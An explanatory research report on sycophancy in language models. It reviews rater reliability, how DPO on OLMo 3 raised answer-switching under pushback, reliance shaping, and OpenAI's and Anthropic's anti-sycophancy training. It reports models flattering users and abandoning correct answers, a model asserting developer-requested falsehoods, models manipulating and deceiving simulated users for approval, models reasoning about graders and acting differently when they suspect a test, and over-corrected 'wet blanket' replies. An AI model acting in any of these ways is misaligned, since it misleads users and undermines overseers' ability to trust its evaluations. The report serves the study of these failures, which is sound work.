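*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) compared how lay raters, clinically trained raters and language models judge emotional support. GPT-5.6, given either no special instructions or the role of a friend or therapist, answered Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The raters checked its replies for nine behaviors in three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of events or of other people. The validating reply to the concert-goer both soothes ("It's painful when your sister won't pick up") and endorses ("she shouldn't shut you out").

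Two raters from a university counseling program checked 60 replies for endorsement and the other behaviors. About three lay raters also checked each reply, using a simplified version of the same rubric. In the 30 cases where both counseling raters marked a kind of endorsement as present, a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18 (60%). The lay raters' false alarm rate was 14%. They missed much of the endorsement even though they had been instructed to look for it.

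Lay raters also found the three roles about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend endorsed users more and reframed less than the therapist. This is limited evidence that raters overlook sycophancy, because the difference in endorsement was only about 0.3 standard deviations. Endorsement can also be appropriate, so a rater who doesn't penalize it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

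The trained raters also had trouble. The table shows how well different raters agreed on the strength of each behavior. The figures are weighted kappas, except for pairs of lay raters, for whom Chi and colleagues used a related measure of reliability.

| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
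| Lay average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and trained average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and trained average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The trained raters agreed well about comfort but much less about endorsement, the behavior closest to sycophancy. Averaging several people's ratings helps if their disagreements are random. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* raters has a reliability of

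*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

To reach a reliability of 0.8 for endorsement, a developer would need about 6 trained raters per reply (*r* = 0.40) or about 46 lay raters (*r* = 0.08). These numbers are rough because the samples were small, but they suggest that using trained raters saves a lot of labor. Reliability measures only consistency, so 46 raters who all like replies that agree with the user would be very reliable and still favor the sycophantic reply.

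The two language models agreed more closely with the trained raters' average than the lay raters did. A developer who replaced either model with a small group of lay raters would probably get worse grades for endorsement and pay more for them. But the models had a detailed rubric, and like the FIGS judge, they might do much worse without one. They may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies, as Chi and colleagues warn.

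Replacing model grades with human ones would therefore not remove the problem, and much depends on who does the grading. Users' own votes are the riskiest, because users have the strongest reason to like agreement, and the GPT-4o update showed that their approval can look like success. Independent lay raters have less reason to favor the user, but they miss much of the endorsement that is calmly worded. Having several trained raters grade each reply would be the best of these options, but it would be far too expensive for the many thousands of grades that training needs. A developer could afford a few hundred such grades and use them to check calm replies that a model judge has passed, where both the judge and lay raters are most likely to have missed something.

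## Is the fault visible in single replies?

A judge can penalize sycophancy only where it appears in the replies it reads. If a model can become sycophantic by training on replies that contain none, even a perfect judge would approve the training data and fail to prevent the problem. Something close to this happened to OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues traced how it happened.

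### How OLMo 3 learned to give way

OLMo 3's developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each stage, so outsiders can see when a behavior appears. After learning from ordinary text, the 7-billion-parameter version went through three more stages. It learned to imitate example replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then went through DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

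Blank and colleagues asked OLMo 3 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected to each answer. They used 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None named another answer. They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic. The model switched 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% at the end of training.

Nearly all the preference pairs came from two sources of about 125,000 pairs each. For the first, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 open models and picked a better and a worse reply for each pair. For the second, the developers marked a strong model's reply (from Qwen3-32B) as chosen and a weak model's reply (from Qwen3-0.6B) as rejected, without having a judge read either. This method, called delta learning, relies on the model being trained to learn from the difference in quality between the two replies.

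Delta learning builds the label into the example, as do the methods that avoid having to recognize sycophancy. Here it did more harm than using a judge. DPO on only the judged half raised the switching rate from 12% to 21%, while DPO on only the unjudged half raised it to 35%, or 38% in the paper's detailed results.

### The gap between the two writers

Qwen3-32B isn't especially sycophantic. It switched 13.6% of the time on the same test, about as often as OLMo 3 did before DPO. But Qwen3-0.6B switched only 0.6% of the time, and a student trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's replies to Qwen3-0.6B's became more sycophantic than either of them.

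The mathematics of DPO suggests why. DPO implicitly gives each reply a score, which rises as the reply becomes more probable than it was under the starting model. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. If one model wrote every chosen reply and another wrote every rejected one, the score that fits best is

ln(probability that the chosen model writes this reply / probability that the rejected model writes it)

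If you had to guess which of two replies Qwen3-32B wrote and which Qwen3-0.6B wrote, your best guess for Qwen3-32B would be the reply more typical of it relative to Qwen3-0.6B. DPO therefore teaches the student to write more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B in every way they differ, including ways the developers never considered, such as how readily the models back down.

Qwen3-32B's odds of switching are about 26 times those of Qwen3-0.6B. If the student had multiplied its odds by 26, its switching rate would have risen from 12.5% to 79%. It learned only part of the difference, but still ended up switching more often than either teacher.

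Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 students on replies from nine models, always pairing models from the same family. The log ratio of the two teachers' switching rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with each model's switching rate in brackets.

| Chosen replies from | Rejected replies from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
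| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

OLMo-2-7B is the most sycophantic model in the table, but the student trained to prefer its replies reached only 17.9%, because the model that wrote the rejected replies also often gave in.

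The two pairs of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B don't fit the correlation. Qwen3-14B switched slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its replies doubled the student's rate, and preferring Qwen3-4B's replies halved it. In most of the pairs, the larger model is also more sycophantic, so some of the correlation may come from another difference between strong and weak models. The OLMo 2 pairs are evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, because the larger model there is less sycophantic and the student's rate still followed sycophancy.

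For the last row, the researchers reversed the labels but kept the same prompts and replies. The student's rate fell to 0.6%, well below the 12% it had before DPO, so the labels caused the rise. But reversing them does not solve the problem, because the student also learned to write like a much weaker model. It answered 39% of ordinary test questions correctly, compared with 58% under the original labels, partly because many of its answers ran past the length limit before naming an option. It also still switched 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer.

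Training the student to imitate the chosen replies, without showing it the rejected ones, raised its switching rate to just 21%. Six other methods that, like DPO, train on both chosen and rejected replies raised it to between 32% and 45%. Much of the effect therefore depends on the contrast between the two kinds of reply.

### What a judge found in the data

OLMo 3's preference data contains almost no examples of the behavior that the model learned from it. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one exchange with the user. Blank and colleagues searched these for cases where the user corrected the model on facts and found 11. In those cases, the user typically asked for an update that the model had missed, and both replies complied.

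The data could still have rewarded agreement more generally, as Shapira and colleagues' theory would suggest. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 score every reply for agreement with the user's position, without telling it which replies were chosen. It found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. In pairs where only one reply endorsed the user's claim, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time when the claim was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true.

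These are roughly the labels that a developer fighting sycophancy would want. A perfect judge of single replies would find little wrong with them, and Shapira and colleagues' formula would predict less agreement with false beliefs. But the formula treats each prompt separately, and OLMo 3's tendency to back down seems to have come from training on prompts unrelated to backing down.

Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove the pairs responsible for sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 did not help. Their method doesn't depend on reading the replies. It measures how DPO changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then looks for pairs in which the chosen and rejected replies differ in the same direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior.

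Another experiment suggests why. Students trained on random samples of the unjudged pairs switched 14% of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000. A random 75,000 pairs produced nearly the full effect, so each pair probably contributes a little, and a filter would have to discard most of the data to prevent it.

Sycophancy can also be hidden in a smaller set of pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select such pairs from an ordinary preference dataset. A model scores each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic shifts the model toward the chosen reply and away from the rejected one. The highest-scoring pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, but DPO on them made five models more sycophantic than DPO on random pairs did. Four of the five were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. When Blank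 and colleagues applied the same selection to OLMo 3's unjudged pairs, training on the top 25,000 raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points more than training on a random 25,000, so the signal in that data doesn't seem to be concentrated in any particular pairs.

A model may still detect the problem by examining the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt (standing instructions to a model) that best matches the model's preferences to the labels. If the best prompt describes flattery, the data probably teaches flattery. SALVE detected the hidden traits in the selected pairs, but the signal in those pairs was concentrated. A thinly spread signal like OLMo 3's might be harder to find.

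The signal is easier to detect in some preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that the preferred replies in four datasets were slightly more sycophantic than the others. A judge could find and relabel some of the pairs in which the more sycophantic reply was preferred.

### Penalizing dependence on agreement

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the OLMo 3 experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Sonnet 5 had looked for any agreement, but their judge looked for sycophancy and flagged less than 1% of the data. More of the flagged replies were rejected ones than chosen ones.

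Fel and colleagues first tried three existing remedies: removing suspicious pairs, adjusting the reward for individual replies, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training to show the unwanted behavior, in the hope that it will behave that way only when told to. All three reduced sycophancy, but they also reduced what the model gained from DPO, much as lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) would. They suspect that these methods need the behavior to appear somewhere in the data.

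Their own method, reliance shaping, leaves the data and labels unchanged. It lets the model represent whether a reply agrees with the user, but penalizes the model if its preference for the chosen reply depends on that agreement. Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, by contrast, deducts points from sycophantic replies, which would do little when almost none of the replies are sycophantic.

The method starts by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to giving way. For questions on which a user had challenged the model, the researchers wrote pairs of replies, one apologizing and changing the answer and the other politely standing firm. The direction, *v*, is the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of reply. Adding or subtracting *v* while the model was answering moved the rate at which it changed its answer between 90% and 0%.

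During DPO, let *z* be the model's activity at a middle layer and *s* the margin by which it favors the chosen reply over the rejected one. The method estimates how much of that margin comes from *v*:

*ν* = (how much *s* rises per unit of movement along *v*) × (how far *z* already lies along *v*)

If *z* lies 2 units along *v* and each unit adds 0.3 to the margin, then *ν* is 0.6. Training minimizes

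DPO loss + λ × average of *ν*²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, this example would add 0.18. Because *ν* is squared, the penalty applies equally if the model favors a reply for agreeing or for disagreeing. To fit the labels, the model has to rely on other differences between the replies, such as accuracy or clarity.

With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the average score on six general-ability benchmarks was about as high as after ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is less certain because ordinary DPO had made it only slightly more sycophantic. Penalties that measured dependence on *v* in some other ways worked no better than the existing remedies.

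Reliance shaping doesn't require anyone to recognize sycophancy in the training data, but someone still has to name the fault and write examples of it. Pandey found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions have nearly unrelated directions, so a direction for backing down on quiz questions may not cover siding with the concert-goer. The switching test also can't distinguish a model that resists bad objections from one that never accepts a correction, so a developer would need to check separately whether the model accepts corrections.

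### Was the sycophancy there before preference training?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1) and SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters). The table shows their sycophancy scores before and after preference training on SycEval, on questions where the user first states an opinion, and on ELEPHANT without its moral test.

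| Model | SycEval | Opinions | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. On ELEPHANT, SFT raised the three models' scores by 27 to 35 points. Part of that rise may be ordinary warmth, which ELEPHANT's validation scorer also flags. On SycEval, SFT lowered all three models' scores.

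OLMo 3 shows a rise of 3.3 points on SycEval, while Blank and colleagues found a rise of about 20 points. Much of the difference probably comes from what the user says. In SycEval, the user always proposes a particular wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections of this kind, and OLMo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The rate was already so high before DPO that it could hardly rise further. DPO instead changed how the model responded when the user objected without proposing an answer.

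Both studies also found that preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic under pushback and Tülu 3 less so. In the test with bare objections, Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. How the developers made the preference pairs could explain this. A GPT judge chose all of Tülu 3's pairs from replies by many models. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but used replies from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, the rate rose to 27%. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends heavily on which models wrote the replies.

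SmolLM3 fits this explanation less well. Some of its preference data also pairs replies from Qwen3-32B with replies from Qwen3-0.6B, yet its SycEval score fell. It isn't a clean counterexample, because those replies include written-out reasoning, which Yang, Zehr and colleagues switched off in their tests, and because the user in those tests always named an answer.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activity associated with agreeing with users' opinions, and measured how strongly examples from each dataset activated it. On average, SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

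But the highest-scoring dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consisted of math problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. The direction may partly respond to a friendly or personal style. Or SFT may teach sycophancy through examples that don't look sycophantic. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Preference training could also be indirectly responsible. Much of the SFT data came from leading models that had gone through preference training, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure what those models passed on.

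### Choosing who writes the replies

The OLMo 3 results are partly good news for a developer who has only an imperfect judge. Training on pairs that a judge picked from many models' replies produced less sycophancy than training on pairs labeled by which model wrote each reply, both for OLMo 3 (21% against 38%) and on Tülu 3's prompts (7% against 27%). The judge didn't need to recognize sycophancy. Choosing from a large pool mixes replies from different models, so the chosen replies don't all come from one model that is far more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected replies. The judged pairs still made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, possibly because stronger models win more comparisons and also tend to be more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the chosen and rejected replies.

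A simpler way to close the gap is to have the policy write both replies, as in GRPO. The student then has no difference between writers to learn, though it can still learn any preference the judge has.

These conclusions rest on a narrow test. Blank and colleagues trained student models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters, from two model families, and tested one kind of sycophancy. The questions were also easy, since the study used only those that all 49 of its models answered correctly, about 7% of the full benchmark. Models may behave differently on questions they are less sure about.

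The results for advice are less favorable to judges. Yang, Zehr and colleagues gave the models Reddit posts by people the forum had blamed. After DPO, OLMo 3 validated the poster in 88% of its replies, up from 74%, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, up from 66%, though it accepted the poster's framing less often. Tülu 3, which learned from judged pairs, validated the poster in 51% of its replies, down from 56%. But it avoided direct guidance in 83%, up from 67%, so using a judge and many writers did not prevent that kind of sycophancy.

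A judge may miss the cause of sycophancy in the training data but can often detect sycophancy in the trained model's replies. A developer would have caught OLMo 3's change without a sophisticated judge by asking the model quiz questions before and after each training stage and objecting to its correct answers. The same check on advice would still need a good judge.

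## What happened when judges were used in training

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained released models on grades intended to reduce sycophancy, and both report large reductions. These are the most direct tests of this report's question because they involve real products. But the results are hard to interpret, because neither company compared the same model trained with and without the grades, and the graders may have missed some of the sycophancy that remained.

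### OpenAI's sycophancy reward

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI trained its next main model to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) briefly describes how this was done. The company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward.

On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out bad replies, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. OpenAI also compared the fast version with GPT-4o in early trials with real users. In a random sample of replies, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

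The trial with real users is the stronger evidence, because a model can learn to handle the kind of message in a test set without changing much elsewhere. A test made of isolated messages may also miss causes of sycophancy that build up over time. For example, OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, and a random sample of live replies would include these.

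But it wouldn't reveal whether the grader misses some kinds of sycophancy. OpenAI does not say whether a language model assigned the scores used in training, or whether the same grader also measured the improvement. If the same grader did both, any sycophancy it missed was neither penalized in training nor counted in the results, as in the earlier example of a judge that always passed calm flattery.

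OpenAI could have reduced this doubt by comparing the grader's judgments with people's, as it did in the same document for a grader that looks for factual errors. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with that grader 75% of the time. OpenAI gives no such figure for the sycophancy grader.

Outside tests of later GPT models still found a good deal of sycophancy. In Kasneci and Kasneci's tutoring test, about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies were labeled sycophantic, but GPT-5.2 itself labeled none of those replies that way. A grader that failed in the same way could have measured a large improvement in GPT-5 and still missed every reply of this kind. The tutoring results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, since the test did not include GPT-4o, which might have done much worse.

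### Anthropic's training on relationship advice

Anthropic has published more detail, and its work is closer to the quarrel with the sister. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic then used a classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

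It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships came up in 12% of conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones, more than any other topic. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, as in the validating reply to the concert-goer. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

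These rates depend heavily on the classifier's mistakes. If *h* is its hit rate and *f* its false alarm rate, then

actual share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which caught roughly 60% of the sycophantic replies in the tutoring test and raised few false alarms. With those error rates, the 9% measured overall would mean a true rate of 15%, and the 25% for relationships would mean 42%. The FIGS judge caught 82% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. With its error rates, the true rates would be under 3% overall and about 24% for relationships. Neither pair of error rates comes from these conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the classifier's verdicts by hand. But the overall rate is so low that a few false alarms could account for most of it. The finding that relationship advice is much worse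 than average is safer, because it holds with either pair of error rates.

Anthropic looked for the cause and focused on pushback. Users objected to what Claude said in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback adds 9 percentage points wherever it occurs, the extra 6 points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a point, out of a gap of 16 points. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or most of the gap has another cause. Anthropic also mentions that Claude gets only one side of the story, which seems likely to matter more.

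To train Claude, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

Because one model wrote both replies, this design avoids the problem that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. It still depends on how the grader interprets the constitution. The open models that Gaebler and colleagues tested applied the constitution in a way that rewarded sycophancy. Claude may apply it better, since Anthropic trains Claude on it.

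To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it was less sycophantic on other topics too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

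That reply separates a claim from a feeling. The improvement on other topics suggests that the model learned more than answers about relationships. But Anthropic avoids crediting the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. The choice of conversations may also have favored the newer model. If some came from Opus 4.6, they were selected for its particular weaknesses, and a different model might have done better on them without being less sycophantic in general.

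A controlled experiment could settle how much the grades contributed. A developer would train several copies of one model, each with a judge whose hit rate and false alarm rate were known, and then have people assess the trained models' replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues ran experiments fairly close to this one, and both found that changing the grading changed how sycophantic the trained models became. But they varied what the grader valued, not how accurately it recognized sycophancy.

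### Doing well on one test and badly on another

A model can improve greatly on one measure without improving on all of them. Anthropic found this with the Claude models it released in late 2025. In its automated audit, one model plays a user across dozens of exchanges, another judges the transcript, and people spot-check the judge. In a post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1.

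Anthropic then had the same models continue older conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because Anthropic did not first check that each conversation had gone wrong, and some may have needed no correction. Even so, a model that rarely starts flattering may still continue once it has begun, so the improvement in the audit may do little for a user already several messages into a flattering conversation.

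The wording of a request also matters. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models without using a judge. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as two cat names or two job offers. Parikh asked about both options each time, so a model's own preference canceled out. The table shows how often the models said yes on average.

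| What the user writes | Yes |
|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% |
| Luna is the better choice, right? | 41% |
| Luna is the better choice, maybe? | 68% |
| I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice? | about 72% |

Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", and newer ones agree much less. For GPT models, the effect went from +4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude models, it went from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Sonnet 5.5. If this were the only test, sycophancy would seem to have reversed.

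The same models still go along with the user when the preference is worded differently. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual when the user asked "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" the option. The "settled on" wording raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models. Both wordings show what the user wants to hear, so a model that had learned to discount the user's wishes would treat them alike.

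The concert-goer's question, "But she's overreacting, right?", uses the form that newer models resist. The same model might give a more agreeable answer to "I've decided she's overreacting. Is she?" This is a guess, because Parikh didn't test quarrels and a forced yes or no is very different from advice. It would be easy to check, though, and a developer who tests only one phrasing could miss the problem.

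Parikh can't say why the newer models changed. The models may have been trained on requests of this kind, or the change may have come with greater ability. Four open model families whose developers publish versions from different training stages show no resistance to "right?" at any stage, and later training made them agree more with a stated preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference grew from 19 to 42 points during DPO. So ordinary preference training doesn't seem to produce the resistance, and the companies with closed models may be doing something that the open recipes leave out, though it isn't known whether this involves a judge.

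For a developer who uses a judge, the practical risk is in the choice of training prompts. Even a completely accurate judge can leave a sycophantic habit untouched if the prompts never bring it out. Anthropic's training on relationships seems to have carried over to other topics, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would carry over to other ways of asking.

### Less flattery, less warmth

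Some released models have over-corrected, though so far the problem seems mild. Haiku 4.5, which corrected course most often, is also the model Anthropic had trained most strongly to push back. In testing, Anthropic found that its pushback could feel excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this is probably why Opus 4.5 did worse at correcting course. It describes the results as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

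Parikh independently tested the same model, Haiku 4.5. It said yes 59% of the time when asked "Should I go with Luna?", but only 8% of the time when the user wrote "I should go with Luna, right?" The user's wish for encouragement doesn't make Luna a worse name for a cat. Some of the "no" answers may have been a way of declining to choose, but a user would still read them as disapproval.

Later Claude models show a similar pattern. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more of a "wet blanket", its term for an overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports less sycophancy than in earlier models. But the new model was less warm and more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5.

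Mythos 5 was the judge in that audit, so its scores may be biased toward replies like its own. But it rated its successor as less sycophantic than earlier models, so that bias can't explain all the results. The audit also scores warmth, defined as a positive attitude toward the user even in disagreement, separately from sycophancy. The concert-goer's supportive reply could score well on both, so the loss of warmth isn't the same thing as the fall in flattery.

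The improvement in the same audit was narrow. The audit defines sycophancy as unprompted excess in praise, agreement or contrition. Scores for related faults, such as leaving out important facts, evading controversial topics and encouraging delusions, were broadly similar to those of other recent models. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent Claude models. It more often followed a developer's instructions to assert something it knew was false when it considered the falsehood fairly harmless. This is deference to the developer rather than the user, but it shows that a model can flatter less and still say what someone wants to hear.

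Training against sycophancy could plausibly have caused the loss of warmth, since Pulipaka and colleagues' instruction to be factual had a similar side effect. But these models differ in many ways, so the evidence does not prove it.

Some tests can't detect this drawback. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini and had a Gemini model score the replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5. An instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, close to the minimum, while an elaborate procedure for checking the user's claims cut it only to 1.42. But a reply that refuses or stays neutral also gets a 1, so a model could get a perfect score by being cold to everyone.

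Keough's results also suggest that progress can reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the versions in between did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.94. The evidence is limited, because Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also the main judge, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores were Keough and people close to Keough. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, was more lenient on average but mostly agreed. Keough doesn't know what Google changed in training. New rewards may have weakened an old safeguard, as in the GPT-4o update, since a penalty that was large enough for one model may be too small for the next.

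### When the model knows about the grader

Measurements of improvement also assume that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure that Anthropic published about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

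This covers every kind of behavior in the audit, and the choices weren't necessarily better. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If models flatter less when they suspect a test, the audits exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's sample of live replies doesn't have this weakness, which is another reason to give it more weight than the tests on fixed messages.

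Models also think about graders during training. Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5.1 for cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader and the prompt hadn't. By the end of training, this happened in about 5% of the exercises meant to teach the model good conduct. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involve gaming the grader, but it worries that this awareness could undermine oversight. A model that reasons about what the judge rewards is also learning what the judge misses.

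### Filtering out bad examples

A judge can also be used to filter training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. They then used language models as judges to remove problematic replies from the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the trained models sometimes manipulated users in subtler ways.

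Suppose that users liked 100 replies, of which 40 were sound, 40 openly manipulative and 20 subtly manipulative (these numbers are invented). A judge that removes all the openly manipulative replies and no others leaves 60. The manipulative share falls from 60% to 33%, which helps, but the subtly manipulative share rises from 20% to 33%. With more training, the model can get better at subtle manipulation, the only kind left in the examples, because users still reward it.

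That was an early experiment with weaker models and judges, and a better judge would leave less sycophancy behind. Filtering had a different limit in the later work on OLMo 3, where removing suspicious pairs either failed to reduce sycophancy or eliminated much of the model's gains from training. Filtering works best when the fault is concentrated in replies the judge can recognize.

### Training in several rounds

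Developers often train in rounds, with each round starting from the previous round's model. Over several rounds, a small bias in the judge can become a large bias in the model. In the idealized formula, each round multiplies a reply's weight by e^(β × reward), so four rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round at β = 2.

The table applies this to the judge from the earlier example that catches gushing sycophancy but always passes the calm kind.

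| Rounds completed | Replies that are sycophantic | Replies the judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 47% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 1% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.3% |

The first round reduces sycophancy, so a developer who had people check the replies at that point would conclude that the method works. The second round undoes the gain, and after that the model gets steadily more sycophantic while the judge's ratings steadily improve. A real model's results would probably be less regular.

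In this example the judge stays the same. If the newly trained model becomes the judge, the standards for judging can change too. They could improve, as when Burns and colleagues' large models became more accurate than the small models used to train them. They could also get worse, if a model that has learned to write calm validation stops marking it down. The Qwen model that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained on its own grades did get worse, though they didn't measure sycophancy.

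Something like this loop already exists between generations of released models. A copy of Claude graded the relationship advice that Claude trained on, and Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1. If each model learned from the last to be slightly more tolerant of one-sided advice, the audits might never show an increase in sycophancy. Having the same people grade replies from both old and new models would reveal the change.
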